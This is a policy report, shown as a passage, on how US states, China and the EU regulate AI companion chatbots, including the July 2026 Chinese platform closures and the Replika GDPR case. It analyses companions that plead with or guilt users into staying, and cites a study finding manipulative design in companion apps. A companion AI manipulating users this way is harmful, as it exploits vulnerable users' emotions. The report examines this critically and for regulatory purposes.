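The office issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the hearing asked for more time to comply. EPIC, a privacy organization, and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. The final text had apparently not appeared by early December, although the revised draft kept the start date of January 1, 2027.

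### The dispute over differing state duties

A company that offers the same companion nationwide will soon face different duties in each of these states. If a user is 15, the company must show a notice every hour in Washington and suggest a break every three hours in Oregon, while in Idaho a permanent on-screen label is enough. The states also use several standards for when a company is considered to know a user's age.

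Critics attribute much of the cost to vague wording. The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) asks for objective, testable requirements based on concrete product features. That would work for a notice or a memory setting, but nobody has an objective test for excessive praise. Detailed rules also add work. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), from the law firm Seyfarth, warns that Colorado's August draft creates more operational work than the statutes suggest. For instance, a permanent AI label would have to be at least as large as the largest other text on the screen.

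Private lawsuits add to the expense. Oregon requires a plaintiff to show a loss of money or property or another injury, so Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546 the First Chatbot Law with Real Teeth* overstates the risk when it argues that operators will have to "prevent or pay" once any user can sue for statutory damages. But the firm's advice to review insurance and supplier contracts gives an idea of the work involved.

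The US Chamber of Commerce wants Colorado to give companies at least twelve months to comply after it publishes the final rules. The Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objects that the attorney general has only promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations," which doesn't bind future enforcement. It also objects that the state has published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. Both objections are reasonable, since companies may have only weeks to comply with the final text, and the size of the burden is unknown without that analysis.

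Companies can limit the cost by building one product to the strictest standard. Eichen and Leong consider the laws "more alike than they are different," and none of the duties described above forbids what another requires. A permanent label, hourly notices and Washington's limits for all minors would meet many of the requirements. Connecticut's test is the main obstacle, because a company can't satisfy it by adding a feature. The company would have to exclude minors in Connecticut or accept the legal risk.

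The case for letting states experiment is that nobody yet knows which measures help. If Connecticut's test proves unworkable, the state can amend it, whereas a mistake in a federal law that overrode the states would affect the whole country. Legislators have also improved on each other's work. Washington State covered the suggestive text that California had missed, and several states revived the limit on rewards that California had dropped.

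But states can learn from each other's results only if products differ between them and someone measures what happens. A company saves money by building a single national version, but this removes the differences that researchers would compare. Better reporting would still help. For example, Colorado's draft would accept a report written for another state if the operator adds the missing figures, which would spare companies duplicate work and give regulators comparable numbers.

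## How Chinese platforms and users responded in July 2026

By July 15, 2026, when the Interim Measures took effect, three of China's largest technology companies had closed the features that let people build their own characters inside general-purpose chatbots. Tencent closed them in Yuanbao on June 30, and ByteDance and Alibaba followed in Doubao and Qianwen (Qwen in English). The dedicated companion apps Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao stayed open with new restrictions, mostly for minors.

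Chinese apps call these characters agents. Some were tutors or writing assistants, while others imitated celebrities, video game characters, former partners or dead relatives. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao had more than 8 million agents in May 2024, when 26 million people used the app each month. By June 2026 the app had 382 million monthly users, but ByteDance had not published a newer count of agents. The older figure also doesn't show how many of them served as companions.

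### What the notices offered

The table draws on notices and press reports collected in *When AI Companions Disappear* by Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), and on Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026).

| Service | What changed | What users could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Agents closed on June 30 | Copies, screenshots or share images made before the closure |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Agents closed on July 15 | Settings and chats, which users could view until October 15 |
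| Qianwen (Alibaba) | Humanlike and user-created agents due to close on July 10, all agents on July 15 | Copies, screenshots or exports made before the closure |
| Maoxiang (ByteDance) | Blocked interactions in minor mode, two-hour reminders | Service continued |
| Xingye | Minors must give a guardian's details, see fewer characters and have no access from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Service continued |
| Zhumengdao | Real-name checks for adults, a review of existing content, clearer AI labels | Service continued |

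On the evening of Friday, July 3, ByteDance told Doubao users that agents would go offline in twelve days because of "product function adjustments," according to Chen's *Are we human?* (2026). Alibaba sent its notice the next morning, six days before the first of its two closing dates. On the afternoon of July 15, recommended agents still worked in both companies' apps, according to Beijing News' *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026), but Doubao's agent tab had disappeared by evening.

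Saving a long chat history took a lot of work. ByteDance suggested taking screenshots or exporting the text, but one user in Yuan and colleagues' study reported having no export option. A woman who spoke to Sixth Tone had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with an agent modeled on her former boyfriend. If a phone screen holds ten messages, she would have needed about 3,500 screenshots to save them all.

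ByteDance also pointed users to Maoxiang, its companion app. Sixth Tone describes the three months until October 15 as time for users to move their characters there, but the two apps' servers aren't connected. Yuan and colleagues read the notice as an invitation to create new agents in Maoxiang, with no guarantee that existing ones would transfer.

Accounts of the October cutoff differ too. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that ByteDance would permanently delete all related data on that date. According to Chen, the notice said that users would be unable to view or recover the data in the app, and that ByteDance would handle it under its privacy policy. That wording would let the company keep a copy that users can't reach. Users who wanted their chats erased would have been safer using their right to delete them under the Measures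 than waiting for the deadline.

### How users tried to keep their companions

Yuan and colleagues believe their study is the first on how users respond when a national regulation disrupts AI companions. They searched RedNote, a Chinese social media platform popular with young city dwellers, for posts published between April 10 and August 10. A language model screened 4,035 posts and kept 1,556 as potentially relevant. In a test on 200 posts, its labels matched the researchers' 94.5% of the time.

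The researchers then drew a random sample of 120 posts, spread across the weeks before, during and after the closures. They could still open 89 and analyzed these by hand, together with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. Coverage is thinnest for the period after the closures, because 14 of the 34 posts selected from that period had disappeared. If angry or desperate posts were more likely to vanish, the remaining ones would make the aftermath look calmer than it was.

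Some users kept their original accounts and waited in case the company restored the character. Others copied the character's description, chat history and voice recordings to another app, then checked whether the new version could recall what they had told the old one. Users with technical skills connected their own software to a company's model or ran a model on their own computer.

None of these routes gave users full control. The company that supplies a model can withdraw it, and another app can close its agents. Running a model at home avoids both problems but takes equipment and expertise. When one commenter recommended it, another replied that they didn't own a computer. Volunteers helped by sharing export tools and tutorials and by sorting strangers' chat logs.

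Other users canceled subscriptions or uninstalled the apps, and one described saying goodbye and relying on themselves from then on.

These accounts show the range of responses but not how common each one was. People who post about a lost companion may be more distressed, or better with technology, than those who say nothing. Some commenters may never have had a companion. The researchers could not check most of what users said about themselves or the apps.

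### Whether a rebuilt companion was the same one

Moving the files often failed to bring back the companion users knew. In some cases the new app stored the old conversations but didn't use them, so the character forgot shared experiences or referred to events that had never happened. In others the character remembered the facts but spoke differently. One user found that its loving words had lost their warmth, and another compared the change to losing a lover a second time.

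Other users were satisfied. One reported that conversation flowed naturally after the move and details from earlier chats were still available. Another rebuilt the character, the model and the shared memories in a new setting and felt the companion had returned.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that users judged whether a character was still the same by weighing its memory, manner and features such as voice and unprompted messages together, and that no fixed combination of these was decisive. This limits what users can keep under the Measures, which let them copy their chat histories. Even a complete copy preserves only the record of a relationship, because the character's manner also depends on the company's model and memory software, which users can't take with them.

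### Whom users blamed

Some users blamed the regulators, and one compared the platforms to students who are given too little time for an exam and then blamed for failing it. Others suspected that companies were using the rules as an excuse to drop an unprofitable free feature or to push people toward a paid product.

Maoxiang became the main test case in arguments over why ByteDance had closed Doubao's agents. One poster argued that if the rules had forced the closure, they should have restricted Maoxiang too. The poster suspected a commercial motive and called for a boycott. A commenter objected that Maoxiang had its own safeguards and was meant for role-play, so the rules might apply to it differently. Others doubted that this distinction mattered, since Doubao had restrictions too.

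The dispute also divided users. Some Doubao users called people who moved to Maoxiang "traitors" and urged others to post negative reviews of that app to pressure ByteDance. Maoxiang users replied that this would endanger relationships that had nothing to do with Doubao's decision.

Many of the complaints were about how the companies had acted, and some users accepted that regulation was needed. One said they would have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges if existing relationships could continue. Others proposed stronger protection for minors, time reminders, longer notice and read-only access to old chats. The Measures already require several of these safeguards, so these users were in effect asking the platforms to comply with the rules and keep the agents.

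### Why general-purpose platforms left and companion apps stayed

The Measures did not require Doubao or Qianwen to remove every adult's agents. They ban virtual partners only for minors, and no article prohibits user-created characters as such. Yuan and colleagues caution that the timing doesn't prove the rules caused any withdrawal. The rules still seem likely to have contributed, since three competitors acted within about two weeks, and Alibaba's notice used the term "humanlike interactive agents," which echoes the title of the Measures.

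Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the Measures don't cover a tool used for research or writing, but do cover it if it gradually becomes a confidant. Platforms had too many agents to check one by one, Zhang said, so closing the feature was the safest option.

The commentator Tian Feng pointed to the safety assessment that the Measures require from large services. Tian thinks it would make the biggest platforms answer for an unlimited number of user-made characters. But a successful companion app needs the same assessment and also hosts user-made characters, so the assessment alone can't explain why one kind of company left and the other stayed.

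The companies probably responded differently because they had different things to lose. An app that offers little except companionship would have to close if it left the market. ByteDance could lose its main chatbot, used by hundreds of millions of people, if a regulator suspended Doubao over one user's AI girlfriend. Industry observers told Beijing News that the large platforms were isolating this risk and had not given up on agents. ByteDance's actions fit that explanation, because it closed the feature in Doubao but sent users to Maoxiang.

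Money may also have been a factor. The internet analyst Liu Dingding told Ma and Zhang that the companies wanted to spend less on businesses with limited commercial prospects. This is consistent with the regulatory explanation, since companies have little reason to pay for an expensive review of a feature that earns little.

After a general-purpose app closes its agent feature, users can still seek companionship from its ordinary chatbot, for example by asking it to speak like a lost partner. The Measures apply to any service that provides continuous emotional interaction, so they could still cover the app. The platform would have fewer saved characters to inspect, but it might find it harder to notice which conversations had become intimate.

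### Enforcement so far

Regulators had begun to act before July 15. In April and May, Southern Metropolis Daily reporters found companion apps that let users skip minor mode with one tap and had preset characters that made sexual suggestions. A Hangzhou district's internet regulator then had one of these apps, EchoMe, withdrawn for corrections, and it had not returned by July 21. Another app, MoMood, suspended its service on May 21. In Shanghai, a special campaign removed 14,000 agents that broke the rules, according to Tian.

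On July 20 the Cyberspace Administration announced a four-month national campaign to protect minors online. Its first phase targeted AI characters that produce suggestive content, among other problems, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026). In the second phase, officials were to check whether apps verify users who enter or leave minor mode and whether the mode contains addictive features.

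Platforms complied unevenly with the Measures. After they took effect, reporters found that the app Miaowu Xiaoshouji had added identity checks but still offered many sexualized characters. By August, EVE and MoMood required adults to enter their name, ID number and an emergency contact's phone number, according to People's Daily Overseas Edition's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026). Some platforms also locked minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

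Most of this activity concerned sexual content and age checks, which regulators could already pursue under older rules. The ban on encouraging emotional dependence, the most distinctive part of the Measures, is harder to enforce. Zhang Linghan calls the unclear threshold for intervention the greatest difficulty. Operators submit their safety assessments to the provincial regulator, so outsiders can't easily check whether an operator has examined how its characters keep people talking.

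Yao Rong, a professor of education at East China Normal University, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that pop-ups and a mode for minors don't prove that a platform has met its responsibilities. Yao said regulators also have to ask whether the design encourages people to keep talking and become dependent, and whether the platform acts effectively when it finds a risk.

Some apps also handled the changes badly. On July 15, Beijing News found 344 complaints about agents on a consumer site. In one, a self-described minor who had paid for a companion said that pop-ups had altered its character without advance notice and that there was no way to reach customer service. If the user was under 18, the Measures required the operator to stop offering an intimate companion. They also require accessible complaint channels, so the lack of customer service is a separate problem.

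### Rules for how a companion ends

The Measures regulate user dependence in detail but include few rules on shutting down a service. Operators must announce a closure in advance, but there is no minimum notice period. They must also let users copy their chats, though not necessarily in a format that another app can read. An operator could probably comply by giving a few days' notice and advising users to take screenshots.

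A sudden closure is likely to do the most harm to the users regulators want to protect from dependence. Researchers documented grief among Replika users after the app removed its romantic features in 2023. According to the Associated Press' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), Li Linlin, 24, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend in China. They had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years, and she never got to say goodbye. A closure also ends crisis detection, because the operator no longer sees conversations in which a user might show distress.

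Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters. Yuan and colleagues make similar proposals, including more complete exports, read-only access and optional farewells. They have not tested whether any of these would reduce distress.

Helping users move a companion could also prolong the dependence that the rules are supposed to prevent. Sixth Tone, for example, describes the chats of the woman with the 35,000 messages as an addiction that made her cling to the past. An easier transfer might have kept the habit going, but the abrupt closure didn't stop her from looking for a replacement. She tried Maoxiang and paid for a new version of her companion on another platform, but neither felt the same.

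Regulators could treat access to chat records separately from continued conversation. A readable export and several months of read-only access would let people keep their history without encouraging them to chat more. Doubao's three months came close to this, whereas Qianwen announced no access after the closure. Farewell chats and transfers to a sister app need more caution, because the company profits if the user stays.

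A minimum notice period would need exceptions, because the Measures require operators to restrict or stop a service when they discover a major safety risk. Even then, an operator could switch off the character immediately and give users time to download their chats.

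## The European Union: disclosure, manipulation and data protection

Italy took the first major action against a companion app in February 2023, when its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data. New York enacted its companion law more than two years later. The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a 2016 EU law that doesn't mention chatbots. The EU has since adopted the AI Act, which covers companions mainly by requiring disclosure that they are AI, but the EU still has no law specifically for them.

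### Italy's order against Replika

The emergency order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), cites press tests of Replika that found risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The Garante confirmed that new users only had to give a name, an email address and a gender. Replika didn't block users even when they said they were underage. App stores rated it for people over 17, while its terms allowed teenagers from 13 to use it with a parent's permission.

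Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, such as consent or a contract, and must tell users which basis it relies on. Luka, the US company that runs Replika, had not made this basis clear. It couldn't rely on a contract to use children's data, because minors in Italy cannot enter into a contract for such a service. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, also noted that Luka promoted Replika as a way to improve users' mood, and thought this could increase the risks to vulnerable people. But its order didn't prohibit any particular behavior by the companion.

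Luka blocked access from Italy and introduced an age gate, a registration page that asks for a date of birth. Rejected users had to wait 24 hours before trying again. In March 2023 Luka told the Garante that it had also stopped new users from having sexual conversations but still allowed them for people who were active on February 1. Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* lists sexting among the features of the paid subscription.

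The Garante's order applied only to users in Italy, where Replika was no longer available, so the new limit on sexual conversations affected people in other countries. Luka described the limit as part of its response to the order, although the order had not required it for adults. Users grieved when the app removed romantic features that year. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found deep emotional dependence among people who lost access to chatbots like Replika. Some of these people were probably the kind of vulnerable adults the Garante wanted to protect.

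In June 2023 the Garante suspended the block, subject to six conditions, including an age gate, a plan to keep minors out and a way for users to report inappropriate replies. Luka promised a free version for Italy and a paid version with romantic but not sexual content. It planned to use the customer's payment card as an additional age check.

### The fine and what it left open

The Garante fined Luka €5 million for breaches that existed on the day of the 2023 order, according to the authority's press release of May 19, 2025. The decision, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), explains how a data protection law can require age checks. The GDPR allows a company to process only the data it needs for its purpose. Luka said its purpose was to serve adults, so it didn't need children's data, but without age checks it was systematically collecting it.

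This argument works against a company that claims to exclude minors. An app that openly accepted 15-year-old users would need a valid legal basis for using their data, but it couldn't be accused of collecting that data by mistake. The Garante dropped its separate charge about children's consent because Replika was not offered to children.

Two years after the first order, the age checks still had obvious flaws. A child could register with a false date of birth, enter the real one in the profile later and keep using the app. Users could get around the 24-hour wait by opening a private browsing window. The app asked users to confirm their age only if they said unambiguously that they were under 18. The Garante ordered Luka to fix these problems within 30 days.

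The 2023 order had also cited Article 9 of the GDPR, which restricts the use of sensitive data, such as information about health or sex life. Luka argued that users who volunteer such details have explicitly consented to their use. Whether that counts as consent matters for any companion that remembers what users tell it, but the European Data Protection Board's summary of the 2025 decision doesn't list a breach of Article 9. The Garante opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model.

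Luka has challenged the decision in court. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine that the Garante had imposed on OpenAI, mostly on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*. That ruling makes the outcome of Luka's case less certain.

### The duty to disclose AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI. The duty also applies to companies based outside the EU and to free services. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI companions and robotic companion pets among the systems covered. The same article covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose users must receive the same basic notice whether they ask about taxes or treat the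 chatbot as a partner. The EU therefore largely avoids the American dispute over which systems the rules should cover.

The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The Commission considers a line in the terms of service or a vague label such as "assistant" insufficient. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where users may become emotionally attached, as with AI companions. It doesn't specify how often. A company that repeats the notice every three hours, as New York requires, could reasonably argue that it complies, though a regulator might want more for children.

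Providers must also make sure that the system discloses that it is an AI whenever a user asks or seems likely to be confused about it. If a user asks whether anyone is really there, the companion has to say that it is an AI, apparently even during role-play. Article 50 doesn't restrict claims of emotion, so the companion may then add, for example, that it felt lonely all day.

A provider doesn't have to give notice if the use of AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect." To rely on this exception, the provider has to consider who is likely to use the product and what an average member of that audience would notice. The Commission wants "almost no doubt left." It also rules out the exception for products open to a general public that includes children, older people or others who may find the use of AI less obvious.

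Most companion apps are open to the public, so the exception is of little use to them. An app called "AI Girlfriend" would have to give its users a notice, whereas California requires one for adults only if a reasonable person would be misled. A character in a single-player video game may still qualify for the exception if it is clear to all players that it is an AI.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company could argue that the Commission has made the exception narrower than the Act does, since the Act refers to a reasonable person, not the most vulnerable user. The Commission approved the text on July 20 but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The official page, the European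 Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now includes the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

### What applies now

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act but did not change the date for the disclosure duty. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of Article 50 was due to apply.

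| Provision | Relevance to companions | Applies from | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5, manipulation and exploitation | Bans seriously harmful manipulation | February 2, 2025 | None |
| Article 50(1) | Notice that the user is interacting with AI | August 2, 2026 | None |
| Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks in generated content | August 2, 2026 | Postponed to December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
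| Article 50(3) | Notice of emotion recognition | August 2, 2026 | None |
| High-risk rules | Further duties for emotion recognition | December 2, 2027 | Postponed from August 2, 2026 |
| Article 5, new bans | Intimate images without consent, child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 | Added |

The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms the dates for Article 50. A company whose app was already on the market in July had to show the AI notice from August but had until December to mark the selfies its companion sends. The marks help software detect AI content, but users can't see them, so they don't replace the notice.

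The new bans appear in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. They could apply to an app that lets a user create a companion from a classmate's photo and then generates nude images of the companion. They don't affect ordinary sexual role-play between an adult and an invented character.

### Emotion recognition

Under Article 50(3), a company that uses an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. The Act defines these systems as ones that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A companion that detects sadness in a user's voice would probably be covered, but one that infers sadness from the typed message "I can't stop crying" would not, because the text of a message is not biometric data.

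The notice only has to state that the system is in use. A company can give it and still adjust the companion's replies to the user's mood, as long as it follows data protection law and the other rules on such systems. The Act also classifies every emotion recognition system it permits as high-risk, which brings stricter safeguards. The Omnibus postponed those safeguards, so they will apply 16 months after users gain the right to the notice.

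### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 is the part of the AI Act that comes closest to regulating how a companion treats its user. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from a German regulator, lists four conditions for a breach of Article 5(1)(a), all of which a regulator has to establish:

- A company has placed an AI system on the market or put it into service, or someone is using it.
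- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behavior.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Under the Act, distortion means that a technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The regulator doesn't have to prove a manipulative technique, but it still has to show distorted behavior and actual or likely significant harm.

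Neither ban requires proof that the company intended to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Inhumain's *EU AI Act prohibited practices* lists the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Whether pleading with a user breaches Article 5

If a user types goodbye and the companion replies, "Please don't go, I'm frightened when you leave," the message could count as deceptive, since the company has no good grounds for presenting its software as frightened, or as manipulative, since it works through guilt. It isn't subliminal, because the user can read it. The AI notice is not a complete defense, because a user may know that the companion is software and still feel guilty, and complying with Article 50 doesn't make a system lawful under Article 5.

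The company might answer that nobody wrote the plea and that the model learned it from human conversations. The word "purposefully" gives this argument some support, but the argument is weak if the company's own data show that pleas keep people talking and the company leaves them in.

Distortion is harder to prove. A user who stays ten more minutes has made a different decision, but people hear such pleas from friends and can still leave, so one message probably doesn't appreciably impair anyone's judgment. The case would be stronger if the companion sent such pleas every night and used stored information about the user's fears.

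Most cases would probably fail to show significant harm. Ten lost minutes don't qualify, but months of lost sleep, the loss of close friendships or a suicide attempt might. The regulator would have to link the harm to the app's pleas rather than to the loneliness that led the person to use it. Likely harm is enough, so complaints or internal tests showing that vulnerable users stop sleeping could be important evidence even before anyone is injured.

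If the user is 13, the regulator could rely on Article 5(1)(b) and would not have to prove that the plea was manipulative. The article protects a lonely adult less clearly, because it doesn't list loneliness as a vulnerability, and loneliness may not count as a "specific social situation."

A single plea therefore almost certainly doesn't breach Article 5, while a product that systematically pleads with children or people in crisis might. China's rule against obstructing a user's exit is much easier to breach because it requires no proof of harm.

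### Who enforces the AI Act

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50 in most cases, but the Commission's AI Office enforces it when the same company provides both the chatbot and the general-purpose model behind it. OpenAI would answer to the AI Office for ChatGPT, while a small companion app built on another company's model would answer to a national authority. The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

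A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. A companion startup with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000 for hiding that its characters are AI, a small fraction of Luka's GDPR fine.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can file a complaint. But the Act gives users no right to damages, so someone who wants compensation has to rely on other laws.

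### Consumer law and the Digital Services Act

EU consumer law applies to companion apps. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading customers about a product's main characteristics, and the Consumer Rights Directive requires sellers to describe these before a customer signs a contract. The European Commission says the use of AI may be a main characteristic of some services, including companion apps. If it is, sellers must describe it even when it is obvious.

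The directive on unfair practices also bans aggressive practices, including undue influence that significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice. This ban may fit a pleading companion better than Article 5 does, because it doesn't require significant harm. The regulator would have to show that the practice was likely to change an average consumer's decision about a transaction. If a companion says it will die when a subscriber tries to cancel, the connection to a transaction is clear. A plea to keep chatting in a free app is a harder case, although the Commission's guidance on the directive treats continuing to use a service as such a decision.

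The Digital Services Act adds less, because its main duties fall on services that store users' content or spread it to the public, and a companion that talks privately with one person does not spread content to the public. An app with a public gallery of user-made characters may count as an online platform for the gallery. Unless the company is small, it would then have to avoid manipulative interfaces and protect minors.

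The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. This could affect a companion built into a social network, whose owner would have to comply with the AI Act as well.

When a companion service shuts down, the GDPR also lets users ask for a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided. China's Measures don't expressly guarantee this. Yang and colleagues, who studied the shutdown of Moxie, a companion robot for children, consider the technical side of this right underdeveloped.

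### The Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act is the most likely source of new EU rules on companion design, but it is not yet law. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 on problems such as manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalization, and scheduled a proposal for the fourth quarter of 2026 in its work program. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year. Companies normally get time to comply after that, so the rules are unlikely to bind companion apps before 2028.

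In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent.

### Whether the EU needs rules for companions

The Replika case is the best evidence for those who think existing law is enough. Without a companion law, the Garante made Luka withdraw from Italy within weeks and introduce age checks. General laws also cover new products without a dispute over what counts as a companion, and several of them can apply to the same conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that complying with the GDPR and the Digital Services Act can help a company show that it isn't breaching the bans in Article 5. A separate companion law would add more duties just after the EU passed the Omnibus to simplify its AI rules.

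Supporters of specific rules can cite the same case. The Garante acted out of concern for vulnerable people, but the breaches it could prove involved legal bases, privacy notices and age checks. Luka could have corrected all of them and still kept a companion that made users feel guilty for leaving. Knox and colleagues argue that such harms are hard to address under existing law. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) found manipulative design in all five companion apps it examined and calls on regulators to strengthen consumer protection.

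The critics have the stronger case on crisis response and on dependence among adults. Every US companion law described so far requires a companion to refer a suicidal user to a hotline, but no provision of the AI Act specifically does. Adults who become dependent on a companion can rely on Article 5 only if the harm is significant and a regulator can trace it to the product. But a new law would add little on disclosure, since the Commission already expects companions to repeat the notice and to answer honestly when a user asks.

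The EU may not need a separate companion law to fill these gaps. The Digital Fairness Act could ban pleas that make it harder for users to leave, in both general-purpose chatbots and companion apps, without requiring proof of significant harm. A crisis protocol fits less easily into consumer law because it is meant to protect a person's life rather than their freedom to choose a product. Until the EU adopts such rules, regulators could test whether the existing ban on aggressive practices covers a companion that pleads with subscribers who try to cancel.

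## California and New York restrict design for minors in autumn 2026

New York's and California's 2025 laws relied mainly on notices and crisis referrals. In 2026 each state passed a second law, which regulates how a chatbot may interact with a minor. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10. Governor Hochul signed S9051B, which adds Article 48 to New York's General Business Law, on October 28. Both laws restrict flattery, claims of emotion and the use of earlier conversations. California mostly requires reasonable precautions and lets parents change some settings, while New York bans twelve kinds of features for any user the operator has not confirmed is an adult.

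### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

In early 2026, California's next rules seemed as likely to come from a ballot measure as from the legislature. OpenAI and Common Sense Media had each planned a measure on children and chatbots. OpenAI's largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems, according to CalMatters (2026). On January 9 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have amended the state constitution.

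The merged measure required independent audits but dropped the private right of action in Common Sense Media's original, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). Common Sense Media still called it the strongest measure of its kind in the country. Other child safety groups said it would shield tech companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. More than two dozen organizations asked OpenAI to withdraw while legislators worked on a bill, Decrypt reported. They objected that the measure defined harm too narrowly and made it harder for families to sue.

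OpenAI and Common Sense Media abandoned the measure, and the legislature took up the subject in SB 1119. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. Its authors were Senator Padilla (who wrote SB 243), Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan (who wrote the vetoed AB 1064) and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. The bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

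SB 1119 revives much of AB 1064's list of harmful behaviors but drops the strict standard that Newsom objected to. The bill requires "reasonable measures" to prevent them, so one bad reply doesn't by itself prove a violation.

### Determine every user's age or protect everyone

SB 1119 keeps SB 243's broad definition of a companion chatbot. But it exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use and employers that provide one only to their staff (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

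Operators can comply by determining each user's age or by giving all users the main protections for children. Apps mostly determine age by reading a signal from the operating system. California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to collect a user's age at account setup and to share an age bracket with apps: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The bracket's accuracy depends on the age entered at setup.

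A chatbot on a website may receive no age signal. Under the standard in California's 2024 social media law, its operator must then reasonably determine that the user is not a minor. According to Eichen and Leong, the attorney general's proposed regulations under that law would let operators rely on face analysis, government ID or cryptographic proofs of age, but not on a user's own statement. A 30-year-old might therefore open the app without noticing any check but have to scan her face to use the same chatbot in a browser.

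An operator can avoid these checks if it applies the children's limits on memory, notifications and time to every user until it actually knows that the person is an adult. Few companies that earn more from longer use are likely to choose this option.

Operators can also exclude children altogether. They then have to determine users' ages and publish a description of how they do it, but most of the other duties don't apply. This may well be the cheapest way to comply for a companion app with few paying teenagers.

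The age duty starts on January 1, 2027, but the limits on product design start on July 1, 2027. The chaptered text on GovBuddy deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors and gives no later date for the deletion. Read literally, it leaves a six-month gap in which operators owe children neither the old break reminders nor the new design limits. The crisis protocol for all users stays in force throughout.

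### Memory, notifications and time

Legislators amended SB 1119 twice in its last two weeks, on August 17 and 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). The signed text still sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. The daily limit covers all companion chatbots one operator controls, so a child who switches to a competitor's app gets another two hours.

Only a parent can change the default settings, so they stay locked if no parent has linked an account. For example, a 17-year-old whose parents ignore the request can't get more time. Operators must also let parents block access completely for a child under 16. By 2028, and every two years after that, operators must run tests with children and parents to see whether they can find and use these controls.

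The law defines persistent conversational memory as a chatbot's "incorporation of prior conversations for use in future conversations." The definition excludes information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user or apply preferences, including educational settings. With memory off, a chatbot can still use a 12-year-old's reading level or an earlier sign of suicidal thoughts, but it shouldn't ask about a quarrel with a friend that she mentioned in a previous conversation.

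The rules are looser for users aged 16 and 17. These users can continue a stored conversation as long as the operator doesn't use the conversation to build a lasting profile of them. The operator can apparently turn memory on by default for this age group if it has effective controls, such as preventing the chatbot from returning to topics that the operator considers risky for children. According to the text, these controls are needed because memory could weaken the chatbot's safety measures.

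### Replies that operators must try to prevent

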